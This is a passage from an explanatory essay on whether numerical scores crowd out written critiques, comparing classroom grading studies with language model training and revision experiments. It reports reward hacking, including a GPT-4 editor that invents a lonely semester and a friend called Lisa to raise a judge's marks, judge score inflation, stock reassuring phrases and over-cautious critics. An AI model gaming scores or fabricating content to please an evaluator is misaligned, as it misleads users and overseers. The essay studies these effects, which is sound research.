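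But ranking can't be the whole explanation, because Lipnevich and Smith's grades did not rank anyone. The marks came from the scoring program and a written list of criteria that students could consult while they worked, and a mark from the "instructor" still made the comments less useful. The Madrid teachers also gave each pupil their grade individually and did not show how the class had done. Students may still compare themselves with others, since most have years of practice at judging whether a 74 is good.

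Receiving a number does not seem to be enough to cause harm. The same kind of mark did no harm on average when students thought it came from a computer, and it seemed to help the weakest. This evidence doesn't identify a single cause, but who gives a grade and what it seems to imply about the learner both appear to matter. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give pupils identical comments with a ranked grade, a grade against a fixed standard, or no grade.

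### What this suggests about other learners

Comments should be more useful than grades to any learner that can understand them, even one with no pride to hurt, because the advantage requires only that comments carry more information than grades.

A score spoils a critique only if the learner reacts to the number by using the words less. Students seem to do this sometimes, depending on the kind of grade and its source. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that other learners do the same, but not to expect it. The size of the harm is just as uncertain, since Lipnevich and Smith's students kept more than half of the benefit of the instructor's comments when they also saw a grade.

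A test on another learner would have to keep the critique the same and vary only whether a score comes with it. It should also check whether the learner fixes the fault described in the critique, because a total mark can fall for many other reasons. Butler did this in 1988 by counting how many pupils improved on the point raised in their comment, but none of the later experiments described here repeated that count or her memory test. The Madrid results suggest also testing the effect of reading a score separately from the effect of expecting one while working.

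## Which parts of the classroom effect could occur in a language model?

A grade could affect Butler's pupils only if they saw it or expected to see it, but a score can change a language model without ever appearing in its input. Developers can put the score in the model's prompt, use it as a reward to update the model's weights, or use it to train the critic whose critiques the model will later receive. Whether anything like the classroom effect can occur depends on how developers use the score.

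### Where the score can act

A model that reads the critique of the bread answer and its score of 7 can act on the words, the number, both or neither, much like a pupil with a marked paper. If the 7 is used as a reward, the model is more like a pupil who never gets the paper back but wakes up the next morning slightly more inclined to write the kind of answer that earned high marks.

A score that trains the critic works less directly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a solver model answer maths problems and revise its solutions after a critic commented on them, but trained only the critic. One reward was 1 if the critic correctly judged whether the original solution was right and 0 if not, whatever its explanation. Another depended on whether the revised solution was right. A critic trained only on that second reward became too cautious and encouraged the solver to leave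 its answers unchanged. Xi and colleagues also tried giving full reward when a wrong solution became right and only a fifth as much when a right one stayed right. That critic helped the solver correct more mistakes but was more likely to persuade it to abandon correct answers.

A model can therefore get worse advice because of a number it never sees. This might look like crowding out, since the model reads critiques and improves little, but the cause would be poor critiques. A critic can also earn a reward for advice that had no effect. In one set-up in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the judge compares the original and revised answers without seeing the critique, so the critic can be rewarded for an improvement the model would have made anyway.

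### What a reward update contains

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning with a critic's score changes the policy's weights in this direction:

∇θ J(θ) = E[ s(c) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and J(θ) for its average reward with those weights. The symbol ∇θ means the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. The policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability πθ(y | x). Taking the logarithm turns the product of the answer's token probabilities into a sum, with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word). The critic's whole response, words and score together, is c, and s(c) is the number that a program extracts from it. E means the average over prompts, answers and critiques.

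The last part of the formula, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is a direction that makes this answer more likely. The score multiplies it, so a higher score means a bigger step, a score of zero means no step, and a negative score means a step the other way. The critique appears only inside s(c), so two critiques that end in the same number have the same effect on the policy, even if their text differs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes several training methods in a common form like this one, with the reward acting only through the coefficient that multiplies the direction.

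The words can still help indirectly, if writing them first leads the critic to a more accurate score.

### Four answers about bread

GRPO does not use the raw score. It subtracts the average score of the group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

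Suppose the policy answers the bread question four times.

| Answer | What the critic writes | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right about the starch and right to suggest the freezer, but long-winded | 8 | 1.41 |
| B | Right about the starch, wrong to suggest the refrigerator | 6 | 0 |
| C | Wrong that bread merely dries out, right to suggest the freezer | 6 | 0 |
| D | Wrong about both | 4 | −1.41 |

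The average is 6, so the scores differ from it by 2, 0, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences average 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41, which is the standard deviation. Dividing 2 by 1.41 gives 1.41 again. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which would make the outer advantages about 1.22. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, but the zeros stay zero either way.)

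Training makes A more likely and D less likely. B and C become neither more nor less likely from their own scores, although B's critique calls for keeping the explanation and changing the advice, and C's calls for the reverse. Swapping the two critiques would not change the update. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8.

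The policy can still learn something about storage from this group, because A suggests the freezer and D doesn't. But the update gives A's padding the same weight as its good advice, and four answers are too few to separate the two. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each question.

The score also has to reflect which fault the critic considers worse. If the critic thought bad storage advice was worse, it might give B a 5 and C a 7. The advantages would then be about 1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and −1.26, and training would discourage B and encourage C. The critic could have written the same comments with either set of scores.

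A group in which every answer gets the same score produces no update. This happens often when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that N answers, each right with probability p, all get the same score with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. With four answers and a 90% success rate, about two thirds of groups would not update the policy, however detailed the accompanying critiques were.

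### Discarded words and ignored words

The program discards the critique's words before the policy could use them, so a policy trained this way isn't ignoring the critique. Nor can the score have crowded out the words, because they would have had no effect without it. If a developer removed the scores from the bread example, there would be no advantages and no update, and the policy would learn nothing from the critiques. In Butler's study, by contrast, withholding the grades from the pupils who got both would have put them in the same position as the pupils who got only comments, and those pupils improved.

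A policy can ignore a critique only if it receives one. Song, Chen and colleagues describe training in which the policy answers, reads a critique and answers again, with a reward for each answer. They point out that the training objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced the critique, so the policy might learn to get its reward without using the feedback. When they trained a policy this way with ordinary reinforcement learning, its second answers improved but its first answers hardly did. The policy had probably learned to use a critique when it had one, but not to avoid the mistake without one. This is a failure to learn from the words, but it isn't evidence that the reward distracted the policy from them.

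*More Than a Score* (2026) cites other recent methods that use critiques and rewards in the same training run, some of which train on both the first answers and the revisions. In such runs the words and the number can affect the same policy, so the number could crowd out the words.

### Both arrangements in one system

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant first on revisions made in response to critiques, and then on AI judgments without critiques.

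Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They asked it to criticise each answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. In the paper's example, the model offers help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and rewrites the answer as a warning against it. The researchers produced four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing principles at random from a set of 16, and fine-tuned a model on the results. Each training example contained the original prompt and a revised answer, but no critique or score.

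It is less clear how much the critiques contributed. When Bai and colleagues had models revise their answers without criticising them first, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did almost as well as before. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually improvements. Most of the improvement in capable models may have come simply from asking them to remove the harm.

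For the reinforcement learning that followed, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model chose the less harmful one in a multiple-choice question. In the basic version, the second model wrote no reasons. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on the probabilities it gave to options A and B, together with human judgments of helpfulness.

In another version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and then gave almost all the probability to one answer. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduced a paragraph of reasoning about harm to a mild preference for one answer.

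Crowdworkers rated the models less harmful after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on revisions alone. But this doesn't show that models learn more from numbers than from words, because the reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and added nearly a million prompts.

### How much of the critique survives

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods by how much of the feedback they preserve:

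| Method | What remains of the words |
|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | The model trains with the full critique in its context |
| Self-improvement | Feedback decides which outputs become training examples |
| Process supervision | Each step of the reasoning gets a number |
| Preference shaping | A comparison of two answers becomes a single number |

Tayal and colleagues place Constitutional AI under self-improvement and treat its principles as a filter. This fits only loosely, because the model used the critiques to rewrite its answers, not just to select among them. Constitutional AI's later training on AI preferences belongs in the bottom row. The bread example, in which GRPO gets one number for a whole answer, roughly belongs there too.

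The order doesn't measure how much a policy learns. According to Tayal and colleagues, scoring individual steps works substantially better than scoring only the final result, even though neither uses words. Step scores show where an answer went wrong, which is part of what makes a comment useful. If the critic scored the explanation and the storage advice separately, B might get 9 and 3 and C might get 3 and 9, so the two would no longer look alike. The policy would still have to find the advice about the freezer by itself.

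Keeping more words has a drawback too. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with full critiques in its context may learn to follow wrong ones as readily as right ones. That would be the opposite of crowding out, and a test that counted only how often a model followed its critique would not detect it.

A score can crowd out a critique during training only if the critique is still available to use. The top row of the table is the clearest case. In the bottom two rows, training leaves out the critique by design, whether or not the score would have been distracting.

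### Self-worth and comparison with classmates

Butler thought grades made pupils ego-involved, meaning concerned with how able they looked compared with their classmates. Nothing in a weight update obviously corresponds to this. GRPO does grade on a curve, much as Butler did, so a 6 has no effect in a group that averages 6. But all the answers in the group come from the same policy, and their ranking only sets the size and direction of the update, without ever appearing in the policy's input.

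A similar effect is harder to rule out when a model reads its score. Models learn to write from human text, in which people with poor marks sometimes lose heart, and a model could reproduce that pattern even with no self-worth to protect. A researcher could test this by giving models the same critique and the same score of 6, but telling some that the 6 is below the average of other models and others that it is a mark against a fixed standard. If models fixed fewer faults when the 6 ranked them against others, that would be evidence that comparison has a similar effect on them, though it wouldn't show whether models have feelings. Following Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, the researcher could also vary whether the mark seems to come from a professor or a computer.

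Butler's pupils also lost interest once no more grades were coming. A trained policy keeps its changed weights, so it continues to behave as it learned to without further rewards. It could still show something like the pupils' reaction if it did worse when told in the prompt that nobody would score its answer. But this drop could be linked to the reward only if the model did not show it before training.

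### Marks by the easiest means

Some of Butler's graded pupils kept their totals up by writing more short words, which were easier to find. Reward hacking in language models can produce similar behavior. Bai and colleagues found that too much training could make their models overly harsh, or lead them to tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Like short words, kind phrases are easy to produce, and they fit almost any reply.

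The behaviour probably has different causes in pupils and language models. Pupils knew the marking criteria and could decide which points were worth the effort. A model can develop the behaviour without planning or wanting a high mark. If its sampled answers containing a stock phrase score above average, the update makes the phrase more likely, and it appears more often in the next round of samples.

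Evidence for this part of the analogy would be a policy that made most of its gains on features that are easy to add, such as length or stock phrases, but kept the faults that its critiques identified. To link this pattern to crowding out, a researcher would also need to train a second policy on the same critiques without scores. If the second policy repaired more of the faults, the score would be a plausible cause. If neither policy corrected the refrigerator advice, the critiques may have been hard to learn from.

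### Attention to the number

Butler's pupils remembered their grades better than the comments beside them. A language model that reads a critique and a score might likewise give the score too much weight. This is the most direct parallel with the classroom, but evidence on how numbers in a prompt affect models is mixed.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a model's earlier answers into its prompt with a numerical reward beside each one. They found that the answers improved as this record grew, and concluded that the model was learning from the rewards.

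Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the numbers caused the improvement. They gave models earlier attempts at coding problems with the true rewards, with high and low rewards swapped, with random rewards or with none. The models improved by nearly the same amount in all four conditions. A version with fixed sets of attempts covered six models and 360 pairings of a model and a problem. Earlier attempts with true rewards helped in 147 of these pairings, but the true rewards worked better than both the swapped and the random ones in only 14 of those 147.

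The numbers did affect the models' answers. A high reward made one of the models slightly more likely to repeat an attempt, and a low reward made it slightly less likely. But the order of the attempts mattered more. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the prompt, the model reproduced it in 13.2% of its answers, up from 3.0%. Changing that attempt's reward moved the rate by no more than 1.4 percentage points, so a number isn't necessarily the most prominent thing in a prompt. However, these experiments used small and mid-sized models, and the rewards came with attempts rather than critiques.

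Models that judge other models' work seem easier to sway. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave lower scores after seeing information that included an earlier score. Because they saw more than the score, the comparison can't show how much the score alone affected them. It is also unclear whether better models are immune. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which larger or reasoning models were less swayed by such numbers, and another in which stronger GPT models were still influenced by them even when told to ignore them. All of these results concern a model's own estimates or offers, and a judge can follow a score too closely without overlooking any advice.

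A direct test would compare a model's repairs with and without the score. Butler's memory test would be of little use here, because the critique stays in the prompt and the model can copy it even if it ignored it when making the repair. The test should also vary the order of the critique and the score, because position mattered so much in Kwon and colleagues' work.

A clear drop in repairs could have two explanations. The number might draw the model's attention away from the words, or the model might infer from a 9 that the answer hardly needs changing. Testing the same critique with several scores would help separate these explanations. If repairs fell only when the score was high, the model was probably using the number as information about the answer. If they fell just as much with a 3, and also with an irrelevant number such as a page reference in the same place, distraction would be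 the better explanation.

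## Do models revise worse when the critique comes with a score?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment seems to have given a model the same critique with and without a score and counted how often it fixed the fault. Several experiments have run similar tests, and some found that revision went wrong in ways that look like crowding out but could have other causes.

### Essays that impressed the judge more than people

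In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) set up something close to Butler's condition with both a grade and a comment. They had a language model edit each of 23 personal essays from college applications over five rounds. In every round, a judge wrote feedback and gave marks from 1 to 10 for style, depth, detail and grammar, plus an overall mark. The editor read all of this before producing the next version. The judge and the editor were the same model with different instructions, GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

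People with a background in the humanities then marked the essays by the same criteria. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of edits.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and human raters roughly agreed about the original essays. As the edits went on, the judge's marks climbed well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human marks levelled off and fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. GPT-4 also marked too generously, but human marks for its essays rose again in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, although no weights change and the score is only text in the prompt.

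They also had a second, "offline" judge mark the essays afterwards. It was the same model with the same criteria, but it saw one essay at a time, with no record of the earlier rounds, and its marks had no effect on the editing. For GPT-3.5's essays, its marks were close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the judge having followed the editing, not simply on using GPT-3.5 as a judge.

The amount of history mattered less than whether both sides had the same history. The writer and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks pulled away from the human ones when both saw one round, and more so when both saw three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The writer got a score in all four combinations, so a score alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a clear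 gap. (There were only 23 essays in each combination, however, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.)

Pan and colleagues suspect that the writer and the judge rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the full explanation, because the offline judge was the same model too. A judge that has seen the earlier rounds may also reward an essay for following its advice, whether or not the advice improved it.

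One of the published GPT-4 runs fits this idea. The original essay listed general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. GPT-4 made one up about a lonely semester during "my college years". The judge praised this and asked for more, so GPT-4 invented a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer with a cheerful saying. The judge's mark for depth rose from 7 to 9 to 10. Here the model raised its score by doing exactly what the critique asked, so it was not neglecting the words.

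In a run printed in the paper, GPT-3.5 looks more like Butler's graded pupils. The essay was about a student who wins over a reluctant choral speaking team by having lunch with them. At one point the judge asked for specifics about how the student had inspired the team, and for more reflection. GPT-3.5 added two sentences of reflection about an "empathetic and inclusive approach" but no specifics. The essay's mark for detail still rose from 7 to 8. After the last edit, the judge again asked what had happened at the lunches. Butler measured whether pupils improved on the point their comment had named, and by that measure this would be a failure. Nobody has applied the measure to all the essays.

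Even a full count would not show that the scores caused the problem, because every writer in the experiment received them. Essays might have stalled in the same way if the judge had sent only its comments. The critiques were often vague. The judge was told to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the writer was told not to simply copy the old version. Five rounds of revision under those instructions could make a decent essay worse even without scores.

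GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and human raters. *Review Arcade* (2026) uses a similar loop for scientific papers, in which one model reviews a submission and another edits it in response, but it measures progress by the review's overall score. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) tracked how users' preference for a document changed as Gemini, Claude and GPT models made more edits. GPT-4o produced the steadiest perceived improvement by changing little, which suggests that some of the damage in a long editing loop comes from the amount of rewriting.

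### Does it matter how much the critique says?

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse of the missing experiment, keeping the score fixed and changing the words around it. Seven models of modest size translated sentences from the British and German parliaments in six directions, such as English to Chinese. The same models also scored the translations from 0 to 100 and commented on them. Another model then rewrote each comment in a short and a long version. Both kept the score, the main problem and the recommendation, but the short one left out most of the supporting detail and was less than half as long as the original comment.

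For a German sentence about heart disease, the short version gave a score of 75, said that two phrases had the wrong meaning, and recommended revising them. The long version gave the same score and explained what the translation got right, what each German phrase meant, and why the translation fell short.

The original translator then revised its work, and an automatic measure of translation quality, xCOMET, rated the result.

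| Translation | Average quality (xCOMET × 100) |
|---|---|
| Original, before revision | 83.46 |
| Revised with the evaluator's own comment | 82.13 |
| Revised with the short version | 83.30 |
| Revised with the long version | 80.67 |

The short version did better than the long one in all 42 combinations of translator and direction. A second automatic measure also favoured it, on a sample of about 1,000 translations. But even the short version didn't make the translations better on average than they had been at the start. (The first two averages cover a much larger set of translations than the last two, so small differences between them mean little.)

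The score was the same for short and long comments, so it can't explain the difference between them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the score made both kinds of comment less useful, because every reviser's prompt included a score for its translation from "a mentor", placed before the feedback. Liu and colleagues say that tests with only the score, only the problem or only the recommendation are still missing.

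In another test, the evaluators wrote short or long feedback directly, without a separate line for the score. Short feedback still did better, by 1.15 points, which suggests that the advantage of short feedback doesn't depend on a prominent score. The test can't show whether removing the line helped, because these translations came from a different mix of models and languages, and the evaluators could reach different judgments when asked for more or less detail.

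When the models wrote a second version without feedback, quality rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700 translations, so the full evaluations, with both words and a number, may have been worse than no feedback. If the score had crowded out the critique, that would explain a failure to improve, but not why the translations got worse. Bad or unnecessary advice is a likelier reason. The evaluators were asked only for a score, so the comments were whatever explanation they happened to write alongside it, and they had no reference translation to check against. English-to-Spanish translations, which were good to begin with, lost about 5 points after revision, while the much weaker German-to-Chinese translations gained more than 3.

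A score could even help if the main danger is needless editing. The prompt allowed the model to leave its translation alone, and a score of 95 is a good reason to do so. Someone could test this by comparing how often models changed translations that deserved a 95 when they saw the score and when they didn't.

Liu and colleagues also varied the tone of the comments. Neutral rewrites led to an average of 83.50, positive ones to 81.78 and negative ones to 81.69. But the rewriting sometimes changed more than the tone. In a check of 12 negative rewrites, only 7 fully preserved the original judgment, and some made a minor complaint sound serious. The model could have been reacting to a harsher verdict, so these results are hard to compare with Butler's finding that praise affected pupils much as grades did.

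Even a rewrite meant to stay almost identical to the original comment led to revisions 1.87 points worse than those the original led to. Comparing a rewritten comment with an original one is therefore risky. Comparing the short and long versions is less risky, since the same model rewrote both.

### How often do models ignore a critique that has no score?

A model that fails to fix a fault after reading a critique with a score might also have failed without the score. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, measured how often models fail even when the feedback is completely correct. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check. Some tasks set an exact word count and listed phrases the text had to keep. Others required certain words in certain places, or a fixed number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program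 listed every rule the text still broke, and the model had up to eight chances to fix the text.

This feedback contains numbers, such as how many words to add, but they are instructions. None of them rates the quality of the text.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, met all the rules in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.0%. The worst, the very small Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. Size explained only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, in 56.0%.

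Some models might have done badly because they began with worse drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise, in tasks that required an exact word count. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time, while GLM-4 9B succeeded only 8.3% of the time. Models therefore differ in how well they turn a correct instruction into the right edit. In single revisions, one larger Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when asked for any change between cutting ten words and adding twenty.

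Across the three kinds of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained at least one draft that exactly repeated an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues restarted some runs from these points with the same draft and feedback but without the earlier conversation. In the word-count tasks, this raised the chance that a model would stop repeating itself on its next try by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose only to 21.7% and 8.3%, respectively. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models more likely to repeat themselves.

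Earlier rounds can therefore change a revision a good deal even when the current feedback stays the same, as the essay experiment also suggested. In a test of scores over several rounds, it would be hard to separate the effect of the current score from the effect of everything before it, so a single revision from a fixed draft is easier to interpret.

Models also neglect more ordinary critiques. *HelpSteer3* (2025) reports that a model trained on examples of edits left about 30% of responses unchanged, even though the feedback pointed out clear ways to improve them. Its developers added reinforcement learning to address this.

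The opposite mistake is to credit the critique with every repair. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often a model, GPT-OSS-20B, fixed faults in corrupted answers to hard prompts. It fixed the fault in 54.7% of its revisions with a user's written feedback and in 48.5% without any, so most of the repairs would probably have happened anyway. If a score cancelled the feedback's benefit in a case like this, the model would still fix nearly half the faults, and a researcher who hadn't also tested revision without feedback might conclude that the critique was working well.

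In the same paper, an AI judge preferred revisions made with feedback to a simpler baseline, but it preferred revisions made without feedback to those made with it. Apparently, a model can fix more of the faults people complain about and still produce answers that a judge ranks lower overall.

### Experiments with some of the right groups

A full version of Butler's design for revision would have four groups that receive no feedback, a score, a critique, or both. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) tested three of these in *LLMRefine*. They trained a model on human annotations to find errors, then asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, to improve its own drafts with different amounts of help. The table covers drafts in which the error finder detected at least one problem. The first two columns measure overlap with a reference text and the last two measure translation quality, so scores can be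 compared only within a column.

| What the model received | Long answers | Summaries | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original draft) | 17.6 | 25.2 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| A request to improve it | 19.2 | 25.5 | 67.7 | 77.1 |
| A score | 21.9 | 26.4 | 67.5 | 77.2 |
| A list of errors in words | 26.1 | 28.1 | 68.8 | 78.6 |

The score helped with answers and summaries, but hardly at all with translations. The list of errors helped more in every column. This matches the less controversial part of the classroom evidence, that comments help more than grades. But when bilingual professionals compared the German translations, they preferred the version based on the list of errors in 33% of cases and the one based on the score in 27%, with no preference in the rest. So the advantage of words may be smaller than it appears on the automatic measures.

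No group got the list and an overall score together. But the list labelled each error as major or minor, which is a kind of grade. Xu and colleagues tested the parts of the list separately and found that these labels improved translations further. A rating can evidently accompany a written criticism without making it less useful, at least when it rates a single error.

Song and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. Models that saw only their earlier answers and numerical rewards outperformed Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model revises using written feedback, on tasks including arithmetic puzzles and creative writing. However, the model wrote that feedback itself, and Song and colleagues argue that such feedback often contains invented faults, which accumulate over successive rounds. The error finder in *LLMRefine*, by contrast, had learned from human annotations.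 The models given only numbers were also told to try something new or build on their best attempts, and Kwon and colleagues later found that false rewards worked about as well as true ones. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding a number to a good critique.

A test of *CriticGen* comes closest to an experiment that removes the score. Its developers trained versions of a small model to rewrite answers without first giving a reason, a suggestion or any evaluation. GPT-5 then judged how often the rewritten answer was better than the original.

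| What the model wrote before the new answer | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.5% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.5% |
| Score and reason | 61.6% |
| Nothing | 62.4% |

The complete critique raised the success rate by 11 percentage points even though the model had written a score just before it, so the score didn't cancel the benefit of the words. It may have reduced that benefit, but the developers would have needed another version, with the reason and the suggestion but no score, to find out. Half a critique with a score did one or two points worse than no critique and no score. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because the differences are small and half a critique may be of little use with or without a score.

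In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), a model makes a new attempt after reading either a full evaluation with a score or only the criteria. The criteria-only condition leaves out both the score and all comments on the earlier attempt, so either could explain a difference between the conditions.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Liu and colleagues already have 29,400 short comments, each with a score, a problem and a recommendation. A researcher could delete the score from each comment and from the prompt, have the same models revise the same translations, and check whether the models fixed the problem named in each comment.

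An experiment to test this would need to be fairly large, because the effect may be small. Suppose a critique raises the share of faults that a model fixes from 48.5% to 54.7%, as in the study of user feedback. If adding a score cancelled that whole benefit, about 1,000 revisions in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the loss. If it cancelled half, each group would need about 4,000. Comparing revisions of the same draft with and without a score would probably reduce these numbers. The tasks would also have to be harder than counting words, because the strongest models already follow such instructions almost perfectly and have little room to do better without a score.

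## What do policies learn from words, from scores and from both?

A critique has a lasting effect only if training changes the model's weights, and researchers have found several ways to do this with words.

In an early method that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023, a model rewrites its answer after reading feedback, and the developers then fine-tune it to give the rewritten answer straight away. Song and colleagues, who included this method in their work on reinforcement learning from text feedback, say the model trains on a rewritten answer only if it is better than the original. For the bread question, the model would read the critique, replace the refrigerator with the freezer, and then train on the new answer without the critique in its prompt.

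Even this simple method uses both kinds of feedback. The words help the model write a better answer, and the answer is kept only if it is judged better. The method's weakness is that the model learns nothing from failed revisions. Song and colleagues got better results by also training the model to make failed revisions less likely.

### Learning which answer earns which critique

Luo and colleagues wanted to train on critiques without turning them into rewards. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, puts the critique before the answer, and the model learns to write the kind of answer that would receive that critique.

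They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had it write eight answers to each maths problem. GPT-5-nano, a cheap OpenAI model, then reviewed one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. During training, Qwen saw the problem and a review, and learned to produce the answer that had received that review. Bad answers were useful too, because they showed Qwen what a bad review refers to. To get a good answer to a new problem, the user puts praise in front of the problem.

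With the bread question, the model might learn to associate the critique "right about the starch, wrong about storage" with answers that recommend the refrigerator, and the opposite critique with answers that get the starch wrong. If a user then asked for an answer that is right about both, the model might combine the correct parts of both kinds of answer, even if it had never produced a fully correct one. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a surfing banana after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers.

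In a second stage, the model answered more problems, each preceded by praise, and GPT-5-nano reviewed the answers. Training then paired each answer with the review it received rather than the praise. If the model was prompted with praise for a rigorous solution but produced a sloppy one, it learned to associate that solution with a review that called it sloppy.

The policy learned to use the words. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test, when the prompt began with praise, but only 17.1% when it began with a review that called the answer incoherent and incomplete. When the review mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% with praise. An ordinary chat version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whichever review the prompt contained.

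But the reviews contained very little advice. GPT-5-nano was instructed to describe each solution in general terms, without mentioning where it went wrong or how it could be better. A typical review said that the final result was correct but the reasoning was unclear and incomplete. These reviews are closer to a grade put into words than to Butler's comments, which told pupils what to work on next.

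### Why asking for praise resembles a reward

The model that Luo and colleagues aim for gives each answer a probability proportional to a product:

π(y | x, praise) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(praise | x, y)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and p(praise | x, y) is the probability that the judge would praise that answer. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

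Suppose the starting model recommends the freezer 20% of the time and the refrigerator 80%. The judge praises the freezer answer with probability 0.9 and the refrigerator answer with 0.1. Multiplying each answer's share by its probability of praise gives 0.18 and 0.08. When the user asks for an answer that would be praised, the freezer answer's share therefore rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

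Luo and colleagues prove that the same policy is the best solution to a reinforcement learning problem, in which training maximises

E[log p(praise | x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is an average reward, which is higher for answers that the judge is more likely to praise. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are.) So in theory, asking for praise is the same as rewarding the policy for answers that are likely to earn it.

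This method can also go wrong if the judge favors bad answers. If GPT-5-nano tended to praise answers that claim to be complete, a request for praise would make such answers more common. The drift penalty limits the damage at first, but each round in the second stage starts from the previous round's policy. In the bread example, one more ideal round would raise the freezer answer's share from 69% to 95%, and it would do the same for a bad answer that the judge liked.

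Luo and colleagues had a problem of this kind when some of their praise described answers as concise. During training, the answers got shorter and the training became unstable. They think that short answers got reviews praising their brevity, and that training on those pairs made the next answers even shorter. When they removed praise that mentioned length, the answers grew steadily longer, as they usually do when GRPO trains a model on maths. No update in this stage used a score, so a policy can apparently optimise for the wording of praise much as it would for a number.

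### Did GRPO over-optimize the judge's score?

GPT-5-nano gave a score from 0 to 10 in the same response as each review, so Luo and colleagues could train one policy on its words and another, with GRPO, on its scores. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO on the scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
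| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Reviews, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Reviews, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In maths, the policy trained on reviews tied with the one trained with GRPO, doing better on three of the five tests. Changing the number of problems per batch moved the review method's average by 3.4 points, more than ten times the gap between the methods. In general reasoning, the review method clearly beat GRPO from the same starting point, but barely beat GRPO after fine-tuning on correct answers.

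The judge's scores rose quickly under both methods, but later in training the GRPO policy scored higher even though it was no more accurate. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that the review method avoided the reward hacking often seen when policies train on scores.

That is possible, but the solutions may have deserved their scores. GPT-5-nano judged rigour, completeness and clarity as well as correctness, while the maths tests checked only the final answer. GRPO may have taught the policy to explain its solutions better without getting more of them right. Accuracy under GRPO peaked within about 30 steps, as we would expect from over-optimization, but it peaked just as early under the method that never trained on scores. Settling the matter would require readers to judge explanations from both policies without knowing which policy wrote them.

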